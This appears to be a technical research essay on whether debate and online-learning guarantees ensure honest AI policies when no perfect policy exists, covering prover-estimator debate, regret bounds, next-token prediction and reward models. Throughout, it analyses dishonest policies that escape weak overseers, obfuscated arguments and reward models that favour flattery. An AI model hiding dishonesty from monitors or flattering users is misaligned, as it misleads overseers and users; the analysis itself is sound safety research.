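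Whether an average of 10 errors per run is comfortably below 50 depends on how the errors cluster. If they are independent, a run with 50 errors is practically impossible. But the average is also 10 if one run in five contains 50 errors and the others contain none. The average alone guarantees that the chance of 50 or more errors is below one in 1,000 only if the error rate is below 0.0005 per cent. Buhl and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution for ε, which addresses the problem only if the distribution allows for runs with an error rate far above average.

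Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from accumulating across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that different runs might still coordinate because they use the same underlying model. A shared flaw can do similar damage without any coordination. If every policy in the class overstates how well a certain monitoring method works, the papers from all the runs will err in the same direction, and a reset will not correct this because it does not change the weights.

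### Equilibrium between restricted debaters

The equilibrium in the first claim is over policies, meaning that neither debater can increase its expected payoff by switching to other weights that the class allows. Low regret leads to the same kind of equilibrium. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier work treats debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs, in which the average play of no-regret learners converges to an equilibrium. That work assumes that the equilibrium answer is correct.

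An example shows why a restricted class can break this assumption. Alice reports whether pieces of code contain a bug, and Bob tries to refute her. One piece in ten contains a subtle bug. Alice gets 1 if her report stands and −1 if Bob refutes it by pointing to a bug, and Bob gets the opposite. Alice's "all clear" policy never reports a bug, while her honest policy reports every bug correctly. Bob's weak policy misses all the subtle bugs, and his strong policy finds them.

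| Policies Alice can use | Policies Bob can use | Alice's average payoff in equilibrium | Alice's dishonesty rate in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | Weak | 1 | 10% |
| All clear | Weak, strong | 0.8 | 10% |
| All clear, honest | Weak | 1 | Anywhere from 0% to 10% |
| All clear, honest | Weak, strong | 1 | 0% |

Equilibrium guarantees honesty only when Alice has an honest policy and Bob has a policy that can expose her if she doesn't use it. When Bob is weak, Alice can be dishonest and still receive the highest possible payoff, so a developer watching the payoffs would see nothing wrong. A strong Bob makes the problem visible, but Alice cannot become honest if the only policy in her class is to say "all clear".

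### What prover-estimator debate assumes and proves

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out in full the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. The protocol addresses obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that one of her claims about the ranges is false. But to find the false claim they would have to factor the number, and there is no known efficient classical method for doing that.

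In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits a question into q subquestions, and Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to their answers. Alice picks a subquestion on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subquestion for d levels, until a human judges the last one. Alice gains when she correctly identifies the direction of an inconsistency between Bob's successive estimates, and the rewards increase at each level. If she has hidden one false claim among q and cannot locate it herself, Bob doesn't have to find it. He can give each claim a 1/q chance of being false, which leaves her little to exploit.

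Completeness, one of the guarantee's two halves, means that an honest Alice can earn a certain minimum payoff. It requires two assumptions. One is that a single policy in Alice's class, such as the class of all language models of a given size, answers the original question and every subquestion correctly on nearly all inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this provability, and it serves as the realizability assumption.

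The other assumption is stability, which means that small errors in the subquestions cannot have a large effect on the main answer. Suppose a claim holds if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means overturning a quarter of the supporting studies, which gives a stability number s of 4. (The paper writes this number as ρ, the letter used above for the stake.) If the claim needs all q steps to be correct, as in a mathematical proof, s is q. An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

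Soundness says that Bob can limit the payoff of a dishonest Alice, and it needs neither assumption. For any policy in Alice's class, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / s^(d+1) + η

where η is a small allowance. An honest Alice, under the two assumptions, can earn at least 1/s^(d+1) on nearly all inputs.

Together the two halves imply that training to equilibrium produces mostly correct answers, but only if the class already contains an excellent policy. In this equilibrium, Alice commits to a policy first and Bob responds to it. With s = 4, d = 3 and an error parameter of 1 per cent, the theorem requires provability and stability each to hold on all but one in 25,600 inputs. It then guarantees that Alice is correct more than 95 per cent of the time. The theorem shows that the debate rewards lead to such a policy without anyone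 checking the full argument, but it does not show that the policy exists.

The proof that a Bob of limited size exists uses online gradient descent and a regret bound with the true answers as the comparator. The true answers can serve as the comparator because the set of possible estimates includes every function from inputs to probabilities. But each step of the procedure also requires the true answers, so nobody can run it in practice, and the proof doesn't give developers a way to build Bob.

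The upper bound on Bob's size is also large. It includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subquestions. This factor is about 134 million for nine subquestions and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. A much smaller Bob might do just as well.

They suggest that developers can tell whether training has worked from Alice's payoff, which falls below a known threshold if her class lacks a suitable policy. This is better than having to assume success. But with s = 4 and d = 3, an Alice who is right 98 per cent of the time earns at most 0.00383 plus η, while the threshold for a perfect Alice is 0.00391. The developer would need a very precise estimate of her payoff, and a Bob trained well enough to hold it down.

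### Follow-up work in 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the guarantee for the same class of stable problems. Alice again splits a question into subquestions, but now she answers them herself. Bob rejects her argument if it is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a subquestion at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure without knowing which answer is wrong. In the example of the studies, if Alice's claim about the majority is false, at least a quarter of the studies she counts as supporting it do not support it, so picking one of those she counts at random finds an error at least a quarter of the time.

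A single debate over d levels exposes a false answer with probability at least 1/s^d. For s = 4 and d = 3 that is 1 in 64, and 293 debates raise the chance above 99 per cent. The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do substantially better.

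Completeness still requires an Alice who can solve every subquestion. If her class contains no such policy, knowing that honesty is dominant does not tell us which of the remaining policies earns the most. Suppose one policy gives a false answer and hides the flaw so well that it loses only 1 debate in 64. Another gives the correct answer but gets some details wrong, and loses 1 debate in 20. Training on the outcomes of single debates would favour the false answer. Repeating the debates would eventually expose the false answer, but would also reject the correct one.

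Lechner and colleagues ask whether debaters can learn to play well when they don't know in advance which arguments will persuade the judge. In each round, a Proposer answers a question and argues for the answer, a Responder argues against it, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. If the judge's verdicts are always consistent with a rule under which correct answers can be defended successfully, then

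number of wrong answers ≤ Proposer's regret + Responder's regret

Low regret does certify honesty here, because the Proposer's comparator never loses. A Proposer who knew the judge's rule could always give the correct answer and defend it against any reply. The Responder's regret excludes rounds that no reply could have won.

Both the Proposer and the Responder must have low regret. In one example, the Proposer starts with a wrong answer and a weak argument, and the Responder happens to reply in a way that makes the judge accept it. The Proposer never loses, so it has no reason to change and is wrong in every round. This happens with probability one-quarter, so the expected number of wrong answers in a million rounds is 250,000, even though the Proposer's expected number of losses is at most 1.5. The Responder is to blame, since a different reply would have exposed the error in the first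 round.

Even debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can fail. In another example, all the rules the judge might be using agree on the correct answer to all but one question. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposing debaters can get half the questions wrong. The winning argument varies unpredictably from question to question, so the Proposer's regret grows linearly and the inequality no longer gives a useful limit.

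The result also depends on reliable verdicts from the judge. Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which cooperating debaters make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, where d measures how hard the problem is to learn, not the depth of the debate. If the judge is wrong in k rounds, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to k × d. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels add about k mistakes plus lower-order terms. An occasional error by the judge can therefore cause many more mistakes in debate, even when the class contains the correct rule.

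## How much harder is learning when no policy in the class is perfect?

The proofs of debate theorems require the assumption that an honest policy exists. Online learning does not require this assumption, since Hedge's guarantee holds for any class, but learning is much faster when the class is guaranteed to contain a perfect policy.

### The halving algorithm

Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, the overseer reveals the right answer after each round, and one of N policies is never wrong. The halving algorithm works as follows:

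1. Keep a list of the policies that have made no mistakes so far.
2. Answer each question with the majority vote of the policies on the list.
3. When the right answer arrives, strike off every policy that got it wrong.

Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the listed policies voted for the wrong answer and are removed. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M policies remain. At least one remains, because the perfect policy is never removed. So 2^M ≤ N, and the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

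With 1,000 policies, that is nine mistakes. With the roughly 10⁴³ policies in the earlier example (ln N = 100), it is 144, no matter how long the game lasts. Hedge's regret bound for a class of that size is 7,071 after a million rounds and keeps growing.

A single mistake by the best policy breaks the argument, because the algorithm permanently removes that policy and may end up with an empty list. Restarting with the full list whenever it empties doesn't help much. Every policy errs at least once between restarts, so if the best policy makes 20,000 mistakes, there can be up to 20,000 restarts, and the learner can make up to 145 mistakes before each one. The resulting bound is about 2.9 million mistakes, which is more than the million rounds played and so guarantees nothing.

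Halving is also deterministic, so anyone who knows the algorithm and the history can predict its next answer. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) recall in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that no deterministic learner can have an agnostic guarantee if the class contains two or more policies. Suppose one policy always answers yes and another always answers no. An adversary that can predict the learner's answers can make every one of them wrong, while one of the two policies is right at least half the time. After a million rounds, the regret is at least 500,000. Hedge avoids this by choosing at random.

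### Small-loss bounds

A small-loss bound covers the ground between these two cases. *Small-loss bounds for online learning with partial information* (2017) defines it as a regret bound that depends on the comparator's loss instead of the number of rounds. If the best of N policies makes k mistakes, Filmus and colleagues show that the best randomised learner makes

k + Θ(√(k log N) + log N)

mistakes on average, where Θ means "equal up to constant factors". When k is zero, this is of order log N, as for halving. When k grows in proportion to T, the regret grows like √T, as for Hedge. The learner need not know k in advance. It can start with a low guess and double it whenever every policy has exceeded it.

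In the class whose best policy is dishonest 2 per cent of the time, k is 20,000 after a million rounds. Ignoring constant factors, the regret bound is √(20,000 × 100) + 100, or about 1,514, well below Hedge's 7,071. The best policy's own 20,000 dishonest answers are added to that regret. They exceed the regret bound after about 13,000 rounds, compared with 125,000 for Hedge's bound. So for a finite class with full feedback, most of the damage from lacking a perfect policy comes from k, and slower learning adds fairly little.

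### The Littlestone dimension

For infinite classes, the Littlestone dimension takes the place of log N. It is the depth of the tree of questions described earlier. An adversary that follows the tree down can declare each of the learner's answers wrong, and some policy in the class will still agree with every declaration. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that the dimension equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee in the realizable case. For N policies, it is at most log₂ N.

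An infinite class can have a dimension of only 1. For example, if each policy answers yes to a single question and no to all others, the learner can keep answering no until its first mistake, which identifies the policy.

A class that looks simple can also have an infinite dimension. Suppose each policy flags code whose risk score is above some cutoff, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The adversary asks about a score of 0.5 and tells the learner it was wrong. It can repeat this forever, each time asking about the midpoint of the cutoffs that are still possible. Some policy in the class fits every answer so far, yet a deterministic learner has been wrong every time, and one that guesses at random has been wrong about half the time. With only 1,000 possible cutoffs, the adversary runs out after nine rounds. Having a perfect policy in the class therefore makes learning fast only if the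 class is also limited enough.

The best achievable regret also depends on the dimension d in the agnostic case. Filmus and colleagues show that it is Θ(√(kd) + d), which is the earlier formula with d in place of log N.

### Generating valid outputs

A model that writes reports has many acceptable outputs, and often learns from examples instead of grades. *No-Regret Language Generation* studies a game of this kind. A "language" here is a set of valid outputs, which could be the set of honest reports. In each round, a generator produces an output that has not yet appeared as a demonstration, and then sees a new demonstration but gets no feedback on whether its own output was valid.

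In the realizable version, some language in the class contains every demonstration, and the generator's mistakes are its outputs outside that language. In the agnostic version, the class may contain no such language. The generator's regret against a language is then the number of its outputs outside that language minus the number of demonstrations outside it, and a guarantee has to bound this difference for every language in the class.

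For a class with Littlestone dimension d, the paper proves bounds of

- O(d log(1 + T/d)) mistakes in the realizable case
- O(√(dT log(1 + T/d))) regret in the agnostic case

With d = 10 and a million rounds, these come to about 166 and 12,900, ignoring constant factors. For some classes, no generator can beat the realizable rate by more than a constant factor. The number of mistakes can therefore keep growing slowly even when a perfect language exists, whereas in yes-or-no prediction it stops at d. The best agnostic rate is unknown.

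An agnostic guarantee is useful when demonstrators are mostly honest. If the class contains the language of honest reports, the number of dishonest outputs from the generator is at most the number of dishonest demonstrations plus the regret bound. For a class of 1,000 languages, the paper's regret bound is about 8,900 after a million rounds. If 2 per cent of the demonstrations (20,000) are dishonest, the generator produces at most about 28,900 dishonest outputs.

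Not every class allows this. The paper constructs a class in which the generator makes at most two mistakes in the realizable case, but has regret of at least T/3 in the agnostic case. The outputs can be thought of as reports that cite numbered sources, with one report for each source and infinitely many for each pair of sources. For each language, all but a finite number of sources are trusted, and the language contains the reports that cite only trusted sources.

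In the realizable case, two demonstrations are enough to reveal two trusted sources. The generator can then write reports citing that pair forever.

In the agnostic case, the adversary's demonstration in each round is a report on a single source that neither side has mentioned before. After T rounds, the adversary picks a language in which every report the generator wrote cites at least one untrusted source, so all T outputs are invalid. Some of the demonstrated sources may have to be untrusted as well, since the generator may have cited pairs of them. There are at most T such pairs, and a result from graph theory implies that the adversary never needs to make more than two-thirds of the T demonstrated sources untrusted. At most 2T/3 demonstrations are then invalid, so regret is at least T/3. Over a million rounds, that is a regret of more than 333,000, compared with two mistakes when some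 policy in the class is perfect.

A developer might not mind losing to a comparator that rejects up to two-thirds of the demonstrations. The paper suggests other definitions, such as competing only with the languages that best explain the demonstrations, but leaves them as open questions. The strategy that makes only two mistakes is fragile under any definition, because it relies completely on the first two sources it learns about. If either is untrustworthy, every later report is invalid.

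### Why ordinary classification has no such gap

In ordinary classification, a learner trains on a random sample of labelled examples. Any class that it can learn when some rule is perfect, it can also learn when none is. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Learning is All You Need*, prove this by turning a realizable learner into an agnostic one:

1. Draw one sample without labels and another with labels.
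2. Run the realizable learner on the unlabelled sample once for every set of labels that some rule in the class would give it, and keep all the results.
3. Return the result with the fewest errors on the labelled sample.

Suppose the best rule in the class is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Step 2 includes the set of labels this rule would give, and the rule is perfect on those labels. Given them, the realizable learner produces a rule close to the best one, and step 3 picks that rule or one about as good. This method needs a larger sample, by a factor of up to about 1/ε², where ε is the excess error the developer will accept. When ε is 1 per cent, 1/ε² is 10,000.

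Online classification has a similar equivalence, since a finite Littlestone dimension is enough whether or not the class contains a perfect rule. The round-by-round format therefore can't be why the equivalence fails for generation. The problem seems to lie in step 3, because a labelled example includes the right answer and can be used to score every candidate rule, whereas a demonstration shows only that one output was valid. For example, a valid report that cites source 7 doesn't show whether a report citing sources 3 and 5 would be valid. In the agnostic game, the comparator also defines what counts as valid, so changing the comparator rescores everything the generator has produced.

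Hopkins and colleagues show that the equivalence can also fail when there are infinitely many possible labels. Each rule's identity could be encoded in the distant decimal places of its numerical answers. One exact example then identifies the rule, but even the slightest noise destroys the code. As with the two trusted sources, learning is fast only because a few examples are exactly right.

### The cost in labels and computing time

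The equivalence for classification assumes random samples. If the learner can choose which of n items to have labelled, as an overseer who can make only a limited number of audits might, the gap in the number of labels needed can be large. *Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (Katz-Samuels, Mason and colleagues, 2021) constructs a set of problems that an algorithm can solve with about log n labels if it assumes that some rule is perfect. Any algorithm with an agnostic guarantee needs roughly √n labels on at least one of them. For a million items, that is about 20 labels against 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Every problem in the set has a perfect rule, so an agnostic guarantee can require many more labels even when the stronger assumption is true. When the task is to find the item with the lowest score, allowing for one item that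 does not fit the class can raise the number of labels needed from a fixed number to nearly n.

Computing time can differ even more. Step 2 of the reduction is very slow because it tries so many sets of labels. Hopkins and colleagues explain that no general reduction can be efficient unless P = NP. The standard example is halfspaces, rules that add up weighted features and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2014) explains that if some halfspace is perfect, linear programming quickly finds one that fits the sample. If no halfspace is perfect, the best exact method known at the time was to try them all, which takes exponential time.

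Approximate answers are also hard to get. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) proves that if a certain kind of random logic problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error rate within a constant multiple of the best halfspace's. According to *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023), doing even slightly better than guessing is computationally hard when the data can have any distribution.

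These are worst-case results, and real data may be much easier. Still, a developer who claims that training finds nearly the best policy in a class with no perfect policy can't rely on a general theorem. In reinforcement learning, even the amount of data needed is usually prohibitive, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) note in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

### Assuming structure in the reward

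One way to weaken the assumption is to apply it to the definition of a correct answer instead of to anyone's policy. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that sees one of many correct answers to each training question. They assume only that the true marking scheme, the rule that determines which answers are correct, belongs to a small set S. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class.

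This is a weaker requirement because many policies can satisfy one marking scheme. If each of 100 questions has three correct answers, 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies answer all of them correctly.

Their algorithm gives each marking scheme a weight of 1 and repeats three steps:

1. Give the answer that has the most total weight behind it, counting every scheme that accepts it.
2. See the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every scheme that rejects it to zero.
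3. Double the weight of every scheme that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

The total weight never rises. Because the learner chose the answer with the most support, the schemes that gain weight in step 3 had no more weight in total than the schemes that accepted the learner's answer and lost all their weight in step 2. The true scheme never drops to zero, because the demonstrations are always correct, and its weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the starting total of |S|, the number of schemes. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|S| mistakes, much as in the halving algorithm, although nobody tells it when it was wrong. A version that trains once on m demonstrations has an expected error of at most log₂|S|/m, or about 1 per cent for 1,000 schemes and 1,000 demonstrations.

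Maximum likelihood, the usual method for training on demonstrations, can fail here. Suppose one scheme accepts only accurate answers, while another also accepts flattering ones. Accurate demonstrations fit both schemes, so a policy that reproduces them but flatters the user on every new question can have the highest possible likelihood. Joshi and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist however many demonstrations there are, even with only two schemes. Their algorithm would give the accurate answer, because both schemes accept it.

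The method still needs the true marking scheme to be in S. If every candidate shares an overseer's blind spot, the bound does not apply. The method also needs demonstrators who are always correct, though a modified version tolerates some errors. With enough data, the modified version's error rate is at most about 1.41 times the demonstrator's, so a demonstrator who is dishonest 2 per cent of the time could lead to a learner that is dishonest 2.8 per cent of the time. The algorithm can give any answer that wins the vote, but a neural network trained to do the same would have to be able to express the resulting policy, so the original assumption about the policy class would return.

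### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Another approach weakens the assumption about the environment. In infra-Bayesianism, a research programme associated with Vanessa Kosoy, a hypothesis restricts what the environment can do without fully describing it. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) applied the idea to a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended it to a wider range of problems, including some kinds of reinforcement learning. In that paper's example of a household robot, fixed probabilities may describe the robot's own movements well, but the best available description of the people around it is a set of possible probabilities.

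Each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every action, and an adversary may pick any distribution from the set in each round. Regret is

R_T = T × V* − expected total reward

where V* is the highest average reward that a learner could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. Suppose an overseer can check code with an automated test or a human review. Under the true hypothesis, the test catches between 60 and 90 per cent of bugs and the review between 70 and 75 per cent, with nothing to determine where in those ranges the results fall. V* is 70 per cent, from always choosing the review. A learner that catches 70 per cent has no regret, even if the test would have caught 90 per cent every time.

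This comparator is less demanding than the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it partly because, for some problems of this type, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. They prove regret of order √T against V*, up to logarithmic factors, in two families of problems.

Some hypothesis in the class still has to be true, but a true partial description is much easier to give than a complete one. This matters most when the environment contains other learners. Suppose Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. As Kosoy and Pathak explain, a strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, and then at least one of them has a false assumption. An overseer and a model that adapt to each other could easily be in this position.

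Efficient algorithms are rare. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors, when the hypotheses are linear constraints and the actions and outcomes each form a ball. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes instead form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle).

The guarantee also allows bad behaviour when things go well. Suppose the automated test catches 90 per cent of bugs. A learner could use it in 78 per cent of rounds, check nothing in the others, and still catch 70 per cent overall. If the class also contained the true hypothesis that the test always catches at least 85 per cent, V* would rise and rule out most of this waste. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the same weakness with an agent that knows hot stoves burn, but touches one after a run of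 good luck that none of its hypotheses explains. The essay does find an improvement over classical theory, because a hypothesis about only some of the observations can keep an agent from failing on a more complicated pattern. But it concludes that the guarantees are still weak and probably need a broad class of detailed hypotheses.

Partial hypotheses also don't add any policies. They help a learner whose model of the world is incomplete, but V* depends on the actions the learner can take, so it already reflects any dishonesty common to all those actions.

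## Can training end up less honest than the best policy in the class?

When the class contains no perfect policy, learning is slower, and training can also settle on a policy that is much less honest than another in the class. This can happen even with unlimited data and zero regret, because the policy with the lowest measured loss need not have the lowest dishonesty rate.

### Two rankings of the same policies

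Suppose a class contains only policies A and B. The overseer catches all of A's false answers, which are crude, but only one in ten of B's, which are plausible. Both policies also incur a small loss for clumsy wording.

| Policy | Dishonesty rate | Loss from false answers caught | Loss from wording | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 10% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

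Regret depends on measured loss, so the comparator is B. A learner that always follows B has zero regret and gives 100,000 dishonest answers in a million rounds, where A would have given 20,000. A learner that always follows A has a regret of 10,000. Hedge's regret bound for two policies is 589, so in this class the guarantee rules out always following A, the more honest policy. Hedge would choose B more than 99 per cent of the time after about 200,000 rounds.

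If the class also contains a perfect policy, C, with a measured loss of zero, a learner with zero regret must have zero loss too. Even if the overseer catches only a tenth of each policy's false answers, any policy that gives false answers has a positive loss, so the learner gives none. The same holds for any sound loss, meaning one that is zero for a perfect policy and positive for every other. Without C, the lowest loss in the class is 0.03, and a policy could have that loss while being dishonest 30 per cent of the time.

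Two sound losses can rank models differently even when the overseer makes no mistakes. Suppose the overseer knows the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Model P gives the right answer a probability of 99.9 per cent on 98 per cent of the questions, and 0.1 per cent on the rest. Model Q gives it 97 per cent on 90 per cent of the questions, and 45 per cent on the rest. If each model states the answer it considers more likely, P is wrong 2 per cent of the time and Q 10 per cent. But P's average log loss is 0.139 and Q's is 0.107, because P is very confident when it is wrong. A model that put all its probability on the right answers would rank first under both losses.

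### Why errors can grow with length

Developers train language models mainly by next-token prediction, which applies log loss to each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how this method performs when the model class doesn't contain the target, which is the distribution of outputs that the model should imitate. Here the target could be the distribution of reports that an honest expert would write.

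The squared Hellinger distance, D², measures the gap between a model and the target. It is 0 when the two produce the same outputs equally often and 2 when they have no outputs in common. For any measure of quality that scores outputs between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the target's. If honest reports score 1 and dishonest ones score 0, the model's dishonesty rate is therefore at most D above the target's.

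The guarantee they look for has the form

D²(learned model, target) ≤ C_apx × min over π in Π of D²(π, target) + statistical error

where the statistical error shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The approximation factor C_apx is at least 1. If it is 1, unlimited data brings the model as close to the target as anything in the class. If it is larger, training may stop short of the best available policy.

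When the class contains the target, the minimum is zero and C_apx drops out. For next-token prediction with log loss, an earlier result that Rohatgi and colleagues build on then gives

D² ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of training examples. The number of tokens in each output, H, does not appear. Adding up the log losses of the tokens gives the log loss of the complete output, so training treats each report as a single observation, however long it is. With ln N = 100, δ = 1 per cent and a million examples, D is about 0.014. The model's dishonesty rate is then at most 1.4 percentage points above the expert's, whether the reports have ten tokens or ten thousand.

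When the target is not in the class, the trained model's D² can grow with the length H, even if the best model's does not. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for some classes the best model has a D² of at most ε², while next-token prediction picks one whose D² is of order ε²H, up to a constant ceiling. This happens even when no model in the class gives anything an extremely low probability.

For example, suppose the expert is always honest and the class contains two models. The careful model matches the expert exactly on 999 prompts in 1,000, but on the remaining prompt it gives each of the expert's tokens half the probability that the expert does. On every prompt, the careless model has a 50% chance of writing an honest report just as the expert would, and otherwise writes a dishonest one.

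The coin flip raises the careless model's log loss by ln 2, or 0.69, per report. The careful model's log loss rises by 0.69 per token, but only on one prompt in 1,000, so the average increase for a report of H tokens is 0.00069 × H. The two increases are equal at 1,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the careful model has twice the excess loss of the careless one, so training with unlimited data selects the careless model, which is dishonest half the time. The careful model would have gone wrong on at most one prompt in 1,000.

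Rohatgi and colleagues also bound how bad this can get. For plain next-token prediction, C_apx is at most of order

H × log W / δ

where W is the largest ratio between the target's probability for a token and any model's probability for it. (W is 2 for the careful model.) If W has no limit, neither does C_apx, since a single token to which a good model gave zero probability makes its loss infinite.

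If H is 1,000 tokens and we ignore everything else in the formula, C_apx is 1,000. If the best policy has a D² of 0.0001, its dishonesty rate is at most 1 percentage point above the expert's. The learned model's D² can be as high as 0.1, which allows a gap of 32 points. At 10,000 tokens, its D² can reach 1, and the guarantee no longer puts a useful limit on dishonesty.

### Robust estimators and smoothing

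The training data contain enough information to avoid this problem. Rohatgi and colleagues show that a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, keeps C_apx below a constant for every H. For each pair of models, it takes the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the observed outputs and passes that ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1. It then picks the model whose worst comparison is least bad.

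In the example, the careful model gains 0.17 over the careless one on an ordinary prompt and loses at most 1 on the rare prompt where it goes wrong, so it scores about 0.17 higher on average, however long the reports are. But the method has to search for the strongest rival to every candidate and work with complete outputs, which makes it impractical for large models.

Changes that need less computation can remove other parts of the formula. To remove the factor of 1/δ, a developer can train several models on separate portions of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among them. To remove the dependence on W, Rohatgi and colleagues smooth the loss by mixing a little of the expert's probability into each model's before taking the logarithm, so that one badly predicted token cannot produce an enormous loss. This requires the expert's probabilities, which a developer has when training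 a small model to imitate a large one but not when the expert is a person. Smoothing would also barely help the careful model, whose problem is many modest shortfalls.

Neither change removes the dependence on H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that fits the model one position at a time has a C_apx of at least order H, even if it knows the target exactly. I would not rely heavily on this bound to predict how real models behave, because the construction in the proof gives every position its own parameters and its best policy has a D² of only 2^(−H).

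 The factor of H multiplies something negligible there, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave finding a stronger construction as an open question.

Methods that use complete outputs can get past the barrier, but computing time limits them. Rohatgi and colleagues study simple models that choose each token using learned weights on fixed features. If the class contains the target, gradient ascent learns it efficiently. If not, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant C_apx, or even certain factors that grow very slowly with H. The result does not rule out a factor such as √H, and it does not apply when the learner can see the expert's probabilities. For models with only two possible tokens, they also give an algorithm that handles K tokens at a time and reduces the factor to order H/K. With 1,000 tokens and K = 10, the factor is on the order of 100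 instead of 1,000, but computing time rises steeply with K.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) objects that the growth in C_apx comes from the choice of distance. Replacing Hellinger distance with KL divergence over complete outputs removes the factor of H from the approximation term. The mathematics is right, but in the example above this divergence equals the excess log loss. By that standard the careless model is better for reports of more than 1,000 tokens, though a developer who counts dishonest reports would still want the careful model.

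### When the inputs change after training

A change in the inputs can magnify the class's errors in a similar way. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, study regression, in which a model predicts a number. Suppose the number is the probability that a piece of software works, and one training question in 100 is about monitoring software. The class contains two predictors:

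- The steady predictor is off by 0.05 on every question.
- The uneven predictor is off by slightly less than 0.5 on questions about monitoring and exactly right on all others.

The steady predictor has a mean squared error of 0.0025, and the uneven one's is just below that. Least squares, the standard method, therefore selects the uneven predictor no matter how much data it has. If every question after deployment is about monitoring, the uneven predictor's squared error rises to almost 0.25, about 100 times the steady predictor's.

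In general, if the best predictor is within ε of the truth everywhere and no input becomes more than C times as common, least squares can have a squared error of about Cε². If the class contains the exact truth, the change in inputs magnifies only the sampling error, which more data reduces.

Amortila and colleagues propose a method that compares two predictors only on inputs where they differ by some margin, such as 3ε, which is 0.15 in the example. The uneven predictor is exactly right on ordinary questions, but the two predictors differ there by only 0.05, so the method leaves those questions out. It compares them on monitoring, where the uneven predictor does worse. With enough data, the method's squared error is at most 17ε², or 0.0425 here, however the inputs change. Amortila and colleagues say the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. It also needs the class to contain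 something like the steady predictor.

Later work studies other versions of the problem. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 analysis by Maran and Szepesvári found the exact factor by which least squares can magnify a linear class's largest error at any single input. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers a learner that imitates an expert in one environment and then acts in another. It measures each policy by how often the policy departs from the expert in whichever environment is worse for that policy. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the best policy's departure rate rises, so it again depends on having one policy that does well in both environments.

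### Learning a reward model

Many developers train a reward model to predict how an overseer would grade an answer, then train a policy to score well on that model. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which the reward model that fits the grades better leads to the worse policy. The true grades, with labels added, are as follows.

| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.875 | 0.75 |
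| Hard question | 0.125 | 0 |

Honest answers score 0.125 higher than flattering ones on every question. But three-quarters of the graded answers to easy questions are flattering, and three-quarters of those to hard questions are honest. Flattering answers therefore average 0.5625 and honest ones only 0.3125.

Neither of the two reward models in the class takes difficulty into account. One predicts the two averages. The other predicts 0.125 for honest answers and 0 for flattering ones, which gets the difference right but badly underestimates the grades on easy questions. Their mean squared errors are 0.105 and 0.281, so regression selects the first model, and a policy that maximises its predictions always flatters the user.

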